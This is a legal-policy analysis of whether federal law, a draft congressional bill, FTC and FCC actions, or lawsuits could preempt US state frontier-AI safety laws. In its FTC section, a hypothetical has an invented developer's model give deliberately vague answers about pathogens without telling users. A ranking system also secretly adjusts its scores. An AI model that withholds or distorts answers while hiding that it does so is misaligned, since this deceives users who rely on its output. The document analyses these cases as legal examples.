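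The draft's biggest addition would be its auditing requirements. Large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization within a year of enactment and then have a new audit every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could order extra audits after a serious incident. Auditors would assess whether the company had complied and whether its precautions were adequate, while the Illinois audit covers only compliance.

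Bullock expects the Illinois system to produce a race to the bottom, because developers will pay their auditors and prefer the least troublesome ones. Developers would also hire their auditors under the federal draft, but CAISI could write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licenses. The Commerce Department could also set minimum quality standards for frameworks. To show why such standards matter, Bullock cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework that California has no realistic way to improve.

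The draft has a serious gap in enforcement. It would penalize a developer for refusing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but Bullock found no clear consequence if the auditor reported that the developer's precautions were inadequate. The draft's whistleblower section protects only people who report violations of federal law. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. If the federal bar displaced SB 53's whistleblower section, those employees could lose protection for reporting work that is dangerous but legal. Trahan's office has signaled that it may fix both problems.

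Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may be less stringent than the state laws, because New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations and no state clearly caps a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But a company that failed to publish a framework for 100 days could owe $100 million under the federal rule, while a state court might count the same failure as one violation.

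State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties and choose to receive confidential incident and audit reports. That would give Illinois more information from federal audits than California now gets under SB 53. But the federal government could override a state's suit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner. An administration that wanted light enforcement could take over a strong state case and settle it for little.

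The draft would raise CAISI's authorized funding from its current $15 million a year to $100 million, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The sponsors' summary gives an end date for the preemption clause but none for developers' safety duties, so if Congress passed the bill in July 2027, state duties could resume in July 2030 alongside the federal ones.

### Lawsuits over harm from AI

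On November 12, 2026, online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Great American AI Act would not automatically end such a suit. Trahan's office says the bill preserves product liability claims, other common-law remedies and general consumer privacy law. The preemption clause would therefore be unlikely to block a family's suit over an injury caused by a released product.

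The November suit is more vulnerable because the groups want an order to stop the companies from training new models, which would regulate development as directly as a statute would. The companies could cite *Geier* and argue that Congress had chosen to let development continue under federal audits, so a state-law freeze would defeat that choice. The groups would reply that Congress expressly preserved common-law remedies, which include court orders to stop dangerous conduct. A court would be more likely to let a claim for damages proceed than to uphold a nationwide freeze. Any claim based on a violation of SB 53 would fail if the bill displaced the duty at issue.

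The 2025 House moratorium would also have left most injury suits alone, since it covered laws and regulations about AI and exempted generally applicable ones. The White House framework would have been worse for plaintiffs. If Congress barred states from penalizing developers for others' misuse, a developer could try to cite that rule as a defense against victims of an attack planned with its model, even if they sued under ordinary negligence law.

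### The *Murphy* problem

The House moratorium restricted what states could enforce and placed no duties on AI companies. That wording leaves it open to challenge under *Murphy*, the 2018 sports-betting case. Under Justice Samuel Alito's opinion, a preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and be best read as regulating private actors. Congress's power over interstate commerce easily covers frontier models, so the dispute would be over whether the provision regulates private actors or states.

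States would argue that the moratorium, like the federal betting law, regulated only states. If Congress barred state legislatures from protecting their residents against AI and set no federal rules, the legislatures would take the blame for Congress's decision.

The reply comes from Alito's discussion in *Murphy* of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which says that states may not enact or enforce laws related to airlines' prices, routes or services. He read it as giving airlines a federal right to do business free of those state laws, although its wording looks like an order to states. A court could read the AI moratorium as giving developers a similar right. States could point out that airlines remained subject to some federal rules, while the moratorium created none for AI developers. But Congress can decide that an industry should be free of regulation, and *Murphy* does not clearly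 require Congress to impose new duties first.

The states would have a respectable argument against the 2025 text but would probably lose. Congress could weaken their argument further by adding a sentence that gives developers the right to build and sell models without complying with specified state duties. The argument would have little force against the Great American AI Act, because that bill directly regulates large developers. It would not have applied to the Senate's broadband version, because states could have declined the money.

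### The argument over national rules

Supporters of the June draft argue that one set of rules would help American companies compete. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), warns against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The sponsors also argue that AI rules will last only if both parties write them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

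The three frontier-model laws are so similar that federal capacity is a better reason for national rules than the patchwork of state laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock argues that without a statute, federal officials will keep handling dangerous models case by case and with doubtful legal authority. He wants national rulemaking, which no state can supply.

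Even so, Bullock thinks the draft would do more harm than good as written. It would displace many laws that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, including parts of a Texas law on AI-generated child abuse material and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would also block new state laws from 2027 through 2029, when he expects AI's risks to grow and states to respond.

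Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) criticizes the bill's distinction between development and deployment, arguing that developers do the core safety work before release. For example, a state may regulate a company that offers teenagers a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but the company might be able to comply only by retraining the model. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* is more sympathetic to the bill but also questions where it draws the line.

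State lawmakers object to losing their power to legislate at all, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Some other opposition comes from groups that rarely agree. The Washington Examiner reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter", that two union presidents gave the bill a "hard no", and that the industry group NetChoice complained that the bill's audits could expose trade secrets. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption needs support from both parties. The reaction to the draft shows how a compromise can have that support and still lack the votes to pass.

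Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states go further, as the Clean Air Act does in many areas. California could then keep SB 53 and add stricter testing rules. Industry would gain little from such a law, because companies would have to follow both federal and state rules. Congress could also displace only the state duties that have a close federal equivalent. Bullock expects that most of the AI safety community would support such a bill or stay neutral.

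### Congress after the 2026 elections

By September 2026 the Obernolte-Trahan measure still had its three-year bar, and no AI safety bill had enough support to move, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a bill but had not released its text. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the industry's warnings a "hoax". Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Congress had not passed an AI preemption statute by early December.

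*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. This makes a bare moratorium on state AI laws much less likely. Republicans could not pass one even when they controlled both chambers, partly because their party was split, as Whittaker described before the year began in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*. They will lose control of the committees and of the reconciliation process that brought the 2025 version to the Senate floor. Cantwell would normally replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee.

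A Democratic Congress has more reason to write federal safety duties. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who helps lead House Democrats' AI commission, wants to pass a national standard, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. He asked the White House and industry whether they would prefer regulation from 17 states or from Congress. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* predicted before the election that Democrats would favor a framework preserving stronger state laws.

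Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the veto could push Democrats toward lighter rules. It could also push them toward a trade in which Trump gets preemption and they get enforceable duties for developers. Trahan has already offered one version of this trade, and in September House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited her work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

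The most likely result over the next two years is that Congress passes no preemption statute and the three state laws stay in force. If the parties do reach a deal, frontier-model laws are among the easiest for Democrats to give up, because federal law could replace most of the duties in those laws with close equivalents. Replacing the many different state laws on children, workers and discrimination would be much harder. A federal frontier-model law of this kind would take most of its text from the California, New York and Illinois laws it displaced.

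## Federal agencies and implied preemption

Unless Congress passes a preemption statute, the administration has to argue that existing federal law displaces state AI laws by implication. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have each begun to make a version of that argument. Since June 2026 the federal government has also reviewed frontier models, so federal officials and a state could make conflicting demands on the same developer. None of these actions currently displaces a state frontier-model law, for reasons that come mostly from Supreme Court cases about drugs, cars and uranium.

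### Field, impossibility and obstacle

*Arizona v. United States* (2012) is an example of field preemption. Arizona had made it a state crime for immigrants to fail to carry their federal registration papers. The Supreme Court struck down that provision, even though it copied a federal duty, because Congress had taken over the registration of foreigners entirely. A challenger would struggle to make the same argument about frontier models because Congress has written no safety rules for them.

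An impossibility argument succeeded in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which patients with a severe movement disorder sued the makers of a generic drug for failing to warn them adequately. Federal law required a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version, so the manufacturers could not strengthen the warning on their own. The Court therefore ruled against the patients.

Obstacle preemption is looser, because a judge has to decide what a federal law was meant to achieve and whether a state law gets in the way. The standard example is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). In 1984 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit airbags, automatic seat belts or similar devices, starting with 10% of their 1987 cars. It wanted a mixture of devices to compare them, bring down costs and win over a skeptical public. Alexis Geier was hurt in a 1987 Honda without an airbag.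 The Supreme Court ruled against her 5–4 because a state-law duty to put airbags in all such cars would have defeated the department's plan.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way, and a Vermont jury found the drug's warning label inadequate. The manufacturer's defense was that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label. The Court sided with Levine 6–3 because FDA rules let the company strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so it could have obeyed both state and federal law. Congress had also long treated state lawsuits as a useful addition to federal drug regulation.

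Both companies had complied with federal safety rules, and each plaintiff argued that the company should have done more. But federal regulators had deliberately given Honda a choice of devices, while the approved drug label was only a minimum. A developer challenging SB 53 would therefore need a binding federal rule that deliberately lets it keep its safety framework private or its incidents unreported, and no such rule exists.

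*Wyeth* also limits the effect of an agency's announcement that its rules preempt state law. The FDA had made such a statement in the introduction to a 2006 labeling rule. The Court gave it no weight, partly because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without giving states a chance to comment. The Court wrote that agencies have "no special authority to pronounce on pre-emption absent delegation by Congress".

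Some justices want to go further and tie preemption closely to enacted text. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine uranium in Virginia challenged the state's ban on mining it. Federal law regulates uranium after it leaves the ground, and the company argued that Virginia's real motive was radiation safety, a federal concern. Virginia won 6–3. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a challenger must identify a federal statute or constitutional text that displaces the state law, and that "some brooding federal interest" is not enough. Only two other justices joined his opinion, and the three others who voted for Virginia relied on narrower reasons. Obstacle preemption therefore survives, but lawyers who invoke it against an AI law should expect judges to ask which statutory text the state law obstructs.

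### A presidential policy is not a federal law

SB 53 arguably conflicts with the "minimally burdensome" national policy in the December 2025 order, but the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal law, not to a president's policies.

The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Three immigrants whom Kansas had convicted for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal immigration enforcement. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that the Supremacy Clause does not give priority to the "enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

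A federal decision not to regulate usually doesn't preempt state law either. In 1990, after a long study, the Coast Guard decided not to require propeller guards on motorboats. A propeller later killed Jeanne Sprietsma, and her husband sued the engine maker for not fitting a guard. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court unanimously let his suit continue because the Coast Guard, in declining to require guards, had not decided that states must also decline.

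The exception, familiar from *Mozilla* and the other net neutrality cases, applies when Congress has given an agency the power to leave a subject unregulated. No agency has that power over frontier models.

### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a five-page notice published on July 7, singled out Colorado's law. The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

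According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), the FTC believes that AI companies promise customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems will try to answer accurately and do what the user asked. Under this theory, a company breaks that promise if it secretly steers a system toward some other goal, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Errors caused by technical limits do not break the promise. The commission therefore concludes that a state law conflicts with Section 5 if it "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" (quoted by Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

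Suppose an employer asks an AI system to rank 200 job applicants by how much they are likely to sell. A state law makes the developer liable if the rankings disadvantage one racial group, so the developer trains the system to adjust its scores and tells nobody. The FTC would say that the employer expected a ranking by likely sales and received something else, so a state law that required the undisclosed adjustment would be requiring deception.

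But the developer in this example could comply with both laws by putting a notice above each ranking to explain the adjustment, since the state law did not require it to keep quiet. The FTC accepts that disclosure can solve the problem, although it wants something more prominent than a line in the terms of service. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, points out that being able to comply with both laws rules out an impossibility argument and leaves the commission with obstacle preemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

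The best obstacle argument, which Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might make, is that a law like Colorado's makes hidden distortion more likely because it pressures developers to alter outputs in ways they may find hard to explain fully to users. That could be true of some statistical adjustments. But making disclosure difficult is very different from requiring deception, and by this reasoning Section 5 could preempt any state law that complicates a product.

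The FTC argues that Colorado's replacement for its original AI Act raises similar concerns, because a developer could still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. However, in its press release, the commission describes a law like Colorado's as preempted only "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", which is true of every state law.

Twenty-one attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They objected in a joint comment that no AI model has a neutral output for a state law to distort (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Developers shape answers at every stage of training, and many stop their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The attorneys general also argued that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress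 has given it, and that the FTC Act has coexisted with state consumer protection laws since it was enacted. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that commented with two other organizations, agreed that the FTC cannot preempt AI laws that Congress has left in place. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, was more cautious and called the possibility of conflict with some state laws "a complex question".

Even a final policy statement would not have the force of law. It would describe how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5, but the commission would still have to prove deception case by case, and a judge would decide independently whether the FTC Act displaced a state law. The FTC has asked for comments, which the FDA failed to do before *Wyeth*, but asking for comments does not give it authority that Congress withheld. To bind companies, the commission would have to write a formal trade rule, which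 requires showing that the deceptive practice is widespread and offering a hearing.

The comment period closed on July 31, but the statement was still only a proposal in late November and has no effective date.

### Frameworks and reports under the FTC theory

The three frontier-model laws do not dictate a model's answers. According to the FTC, a state law conflicts with Section 5 only if it makes a company mislead people about its product. These laws instead require companies to disclose a model's intended uses and restrictions, and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Arnold & Porter also thinks that transparency and risk-management laws can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users.

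The theory comes closest to applying to SB 53 when a developer carries out its framework. Larkfield, the invented company, might promise in its framework to keep its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It could then train the model to give vague answers about dangerous pathogens without telling users that information was being withheld. A vaccine researcher who relied on those answers might have been deceived. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC's examples of deception include a system that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users, so the commission evidently thinks that failing to disclose such limits can be deceptive.

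But California did not tell Larkfield to make its model's answers vague. The company chose that precaution and could have had the model refuse openly instead. Publishing the framework would also make the practice harder to hide. The FTC could sue Larkfield over the hidden vagueness without affecting SB 53.

California's newer proposals could fit the FTC's preemption theory more closely. If the baseline standards that Newsom's administration proposed in November required models to refuse particular requests, state law would directly change their outputs. The FTC's argument would still be weak, because developers could comply with both state and federal law by telling users about the refusals.

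### The FCC's question about AI laws

The FCC raised state AI laws in two proceedings in September 2025, three months before Trump signed his order. Both were mainly about removing barriers to building communications networks. According to Regulatory Oversight, the FCC used one sentence of its inquiry into wired networks to ask whether state limits on AI might effectively prohibit telecommunications service. In a proposed rulemaking on wireless networks, it asked the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt such laws, which suggests it was unsure of that authority.

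These proceedings are separate from the December 2025 order's proceeding on a national disclosure standard, which is still on hold pending the Commerce list.

Industry groups have proposed Section 253 of the Communications Act as a basis for preempting state AI laws, PYMNTS reported. Congress enacted the section in 1996 to open local phone markets to competition. It bars state requirements that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, a company from providing telecommunications service, and directs the FCC to preempt them. A phone company that uses AI to route traffic or predict equipment failures could argue that a burdensome AI law has the effect of prohibiting it from providing service.

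Twenty-three attorneys general from both parties responded that the FCC has no statutory authority over state AI laws, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC to Refrain from Preempting State AI Laws*. They also said the inquiry was too vague to support any action under the Administrative Procedure Act. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and two allied organizations agreed that Congress had not given the FCC this power.

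The attorneys general have the better argument, especially about frontier-model laws. A phone company that licenses a model from OpenAI has no duties under SB 53, because the law applies to the company that trained the model. Even if AT&T trained its own frontier model, publishing a safety framework would not prevent it from providing phone service. Section 253 also preserves competitively neutral state requirements necessary to protect public safety and welfare.

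The FCC would have a better case against a state shutdown order. If a phone network depended on a model and California ordered the model shut down, the order could prevent the phone company from providing service. The FCC might then preempt that use of the shutdown power, though the state would reply that it was protecting public safety.

The Supreme Court has enforced limits on the FCC's authority even over phone companies. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the agency had tried to make states use its depreciation methods for telephone equipment when they set local rates. The Court ruled for the states because Congress had left local rates to them. An FCC disclosure rule for OpenAI and Anthropic would be much further from the agency's statutory role.

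Neither the inquiry nor the proposed rulemaking binds anyone. The FCC would first have to issue a final rule or declaratory ruling, which states could challenge in court. It very likely has not done so, since Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the main federal moves includes no such action.

### The federal review of frontier models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a federal review of the most capable models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and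 can work with officials to choose those partners.

The process is formally voluntary. Trump's order cites no particular statute as its basis, and section 3(c) provides that nothing in that part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

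Developers have reason to doubt that they can safely decline. The export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 came on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order. It also covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and that the government had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement in late June to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners.

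The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the review framework, but would not publish it. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. According to TechRadar, the White House maintains that some of the evaluation has to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information.

Protect Democracy sued for government records on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. It alleges that the executive branch has created a "secret de facto regulatory regime" without identifying a statute that authorizes it. It is asking for the framework's text, the names of participating companies, the terms they agreed to and the government's legal authority, but not the classified tests. Even a complete win would not end the review, because the suit seeks only records, but those records could show states whether participating developers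 have made promises that affect their duties under state law.

The review is voluntary, so it cannot preempt SB 53. The administration's best argument would be that it deliberately chose cooperation over compulsion, much as the Transportation Department chose a mix of safety devices in *Geier*. But the department made that choice in a binding regulation under a car-safety statute. Trump's order tells federal agencies what to do and imposes no rule on developers, so a state law that requires more does not conflict with any federal duty.

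Most of the state duties are also compatible with the review in practice. California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, and the 30-day federal window will normally be over by then. If a serious incident happens during that window, the developer can report it to the state while federal officials continue testing.

Secrecy could cause more trouble. Suppose the federal government told Larkfield that its model had exceeded a classified threshold for hacking ability. SB 53 would require Larkfield to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments in its transparency report, but revealing the classified result could be a federal crime. SB 53 mostly avoids this conflict by letting developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. Larkfield could publish its own assessment and leave out the government's.

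If Larkfield signs a confidentiality agreement about unclassified information as part of the review, SB 53's exception for federal contracts might excuse it from reporting an incident to California. New York and Illinois have no such exception, and a private promise of confidentiality does not normally excuse a company from a legal duty to report. California could therefore receive less information than the other two states because of an agreement its officials may never have seen.

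The export-control directive is a stronger federal tool because it was mandatory and relied on existing export-control authority. But state frontier-model laws do not require a company to make its model available, so Anthropic could comply with both the directive and SB 53. The Illinois audit might be harder to reconcile with a similar directive if the auditor's staff included foreign nationals who could not lawfully see the model's technical details, though the developer could hire an auditor whose staff were allowed to see them.

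### A rule that would conflict with state law

A real conflict would require a binding federal rule, made under a statute that gives an agency authority over frontier developers. The rule would have to forbid something that a state law requires, or deliberately protect a choice that the state law takes away. A federal minimum standard would do neither. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan proposed on November 19 that the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, should set such a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force.

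Suppose instead that Congress gave a federal cybersecurity agency control over reports of AI-run cyberattacks, and the agency adopted a rule that developers must report an attack to it at once and tell nobody else for ten days, so that the owners of vulnerable systems can repair them before news of the weakness spreads. Larkfield would report its model's probing of electric utilities to the agency on the day of discovery, Monday, March 6, 2028. New York and Illinois would require reports by Thursday, but the federal rule would bar Larkfield from telling them until March 16. Larkfield could not obey both, so the federal rule would preempt the states' 72-hour deadlines.

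California's deadline would survive, because SB 53 gives Larkfield until March 21 to report. The duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports would also survive in all three states, as long as Larkfield left the attack out of those documents during the ten days. New York and Illinois could remove the conflict by extending their deadlines to 15 days for incidents covered by the federal rule.

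## The suits against AI laws in Colorado, California and Minnesota

Because existing federal law does little to displace the frontier-model laws, anyone challenging one in court would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has brought constitutional challenges to three other state AI laws since December 2025, and the Justice Department has supported it in two of them. No court has issued a final ruling on whether any of the three is constitutional.

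| | Colorado | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 24-205, on algorithmic discrimination | AB 2013, on training-data disclosure | HF 1606, on "nudification" tools |
| xAI sued | April 9, 2026 | December 29, 2025 | July 27, 2026 |
| Main claims | Equal protection (the Justice Department's complaint) | Compelled speech, taking of trade secrets, vagueness | Free speech |
| Justice Department | Joined the suit | Had not joined by the March ruling | Filed a statement of interest |
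| Early injunction | No ruling before repeal | Denied in March 2026 | Denied in September, granted on appeal in October |
| Status in December 2026 | Repealed; replacement starts January 1, 2027 | In force; appeal argued November 18 | On hold during the appeal |

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. It applied to AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and finance. Businesses would have had to run risk-management programs, assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

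xAI sued to block the act before it took effect on June 30, 2026. The Justice Department then joined with its own complaint, its first formal intervention against a state AI law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026*. The department alleged that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by "compelling and authorizing discrimination", as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg put it. A developer worried about liability might adjust its system's results by race, which is the compelling part. The act also exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and that is what it arguably authorized.

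No judge ruled on these claims before the legislature acted. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decided the company's motion for an injunction, which xAI would file only after the state finished writing its rules. LawFuel mentions a federal injunction, but Jenner & Block's more detailed account describes an agreement that protected only xAI. SB 26-189 replaced the act on May 14, so no company ever had to comply with the original, and anyone who still objects has to challenge the new law.

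Colorado gave way five weeks after xAI filed its lawsuit, but the state had already been backing away from the act for two years. Governor Jared Polis had reservations about it from the start, and businesses strongly opposed it. In an August 2025 special session, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act from February to June 2026. All of this happened before Trump signed the December 2025 order. The legislature's regular session ends in May, so members who wanted to change the act before June 30 had to do it that spring regardless of the lawsuit.

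The replacement is further evidence that litigation was not the main cause. The FTC complains that developers can still be liable for discrimination when customers use their products. The Justice Department had objected to that liability, and legislators who were giving in to the department would have removed it. Industry pressure and the state's own doubts very likely explain most of the retreat, though the suits may have sped it up and given opponents of the act another argument.

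States with frontier-model laws raise much less doubt of this kind. Newsom's administration wants to strengthen SB 53, and the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously. New York's legislators weakened the RAISE Act under industry pressure, but did so before Hochul signed the final version. The equal-protection claim also doesn't apply to these laws, because none of them gives a developer a reason to consider anyone's race or sex.

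### California's training-data law

xAI's suit against California's AB 2013 is the closest test so far of a duty to disclose information about AI models. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used for training. The summary must cover 12 categories of information, and the requirement applies to systems released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). xAI sued three days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

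Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law in March. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* gives his reasoning. xAI argued that publishing details of its datasets would destroy trade secrets, and that the state would therefore be taking its property without compensation. Bernal answered that xAI had not shown that a summary would reveal any unusual dataset or process, and that the company could sue for compensation later if disclosure did destroy something valuable. He also rejected the claim that "high-level summary" was too vague to follow, because the statute lists what a summary must contain.

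On free speech, he applied the test for commercial speech from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a rule to advance a substantial public interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. He thought AB 2013 met this test because it helps consumers evaluate AI systems.

Bernal held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, as Mondaq pointed out, so AI Law Wiki goes too far in calling this the first federal ruling "upholding" a state AI transparency law. He wrote that xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI needed to show a likelihood. He blamed its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), so a developer with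 stronger evidence could do better.

That developer would still have a harder time challenging SB 53. The law lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, so there is little basis for claiming that the state is taking those secrets by forcing companies to disclose them.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization, filed one of the briefs supporting California. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) argues that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

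### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's HF 1606 bans a product feature rather than requiring disclosure. It bars companies that control a website, app or program from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photo did not show. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1. xAI says a platform can be liable without knowing of or intending the result (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*).

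xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it was an overbroad ban on speech. Minnesota replied that the company could not sue on behalf of its users and had no relevant speech interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's views without making it a party to the case. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry, but Gizmodo noted that it did not explicitly ask for an injunction. Neither argument is a reason to strike down a law, because states may usually go further than Congress, and a patchwork is unconstitutional only if it violates a specific constitutional rule.

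On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI an injunction against Minnesota's nudification ban. He wrote that xAI's wait of almost three months after the law's enactment "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the public interest favored the state. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them, including the free-speech question, for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported.

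The ruling protected the law for only four weeks. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the ban on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026).

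The order is unexplained, so it is weak evidence of how the judges will rule in the end, but it suggests that they were less troubled than Frank by a three-month delay. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because a legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The order probably also means the judges saw some merit in xAI's speech claim, since courts normally consider the merits before suspending a law.

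The frontier-model laws are less vulnerable to that claim because they don't prohibit any image or answer. But they do require companies to write and publish things, and the First Amendment also limits such requirements.

### Facts, opinions and compelled speech

The most lenient rule for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so, because the state wanted only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services. Most product labels easily meet this standard, which requires that a disclosure rule be reasonably related to the state's interest (originally, preventing deception) and not unduly burdensome.

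In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that it was probably unconstitutional for California to require large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. Whether a post counts as hate speech is a contested political judgment, and companies would have had to explain their judgments to the state in categories the state had chosen. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the narrowest workable means. It suggested that California could instead have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories, without making them define each one.

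A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had ruled against a duty to write reports on the risk that an online service would expose children to harmful content. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court did not think this took them outside the First Amendment. A frontier-model law therefore cannot avoid the problem just by having documents filed confidentially with a state agency.

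The most useful ruling for frontier-model laws is a recent one on two climate disclosure laws that California passed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled on November 9, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But the court held that requiring the risk reports, or reports of indirect emissions such as those of suppliers and customers, probably violates the First Amendment.

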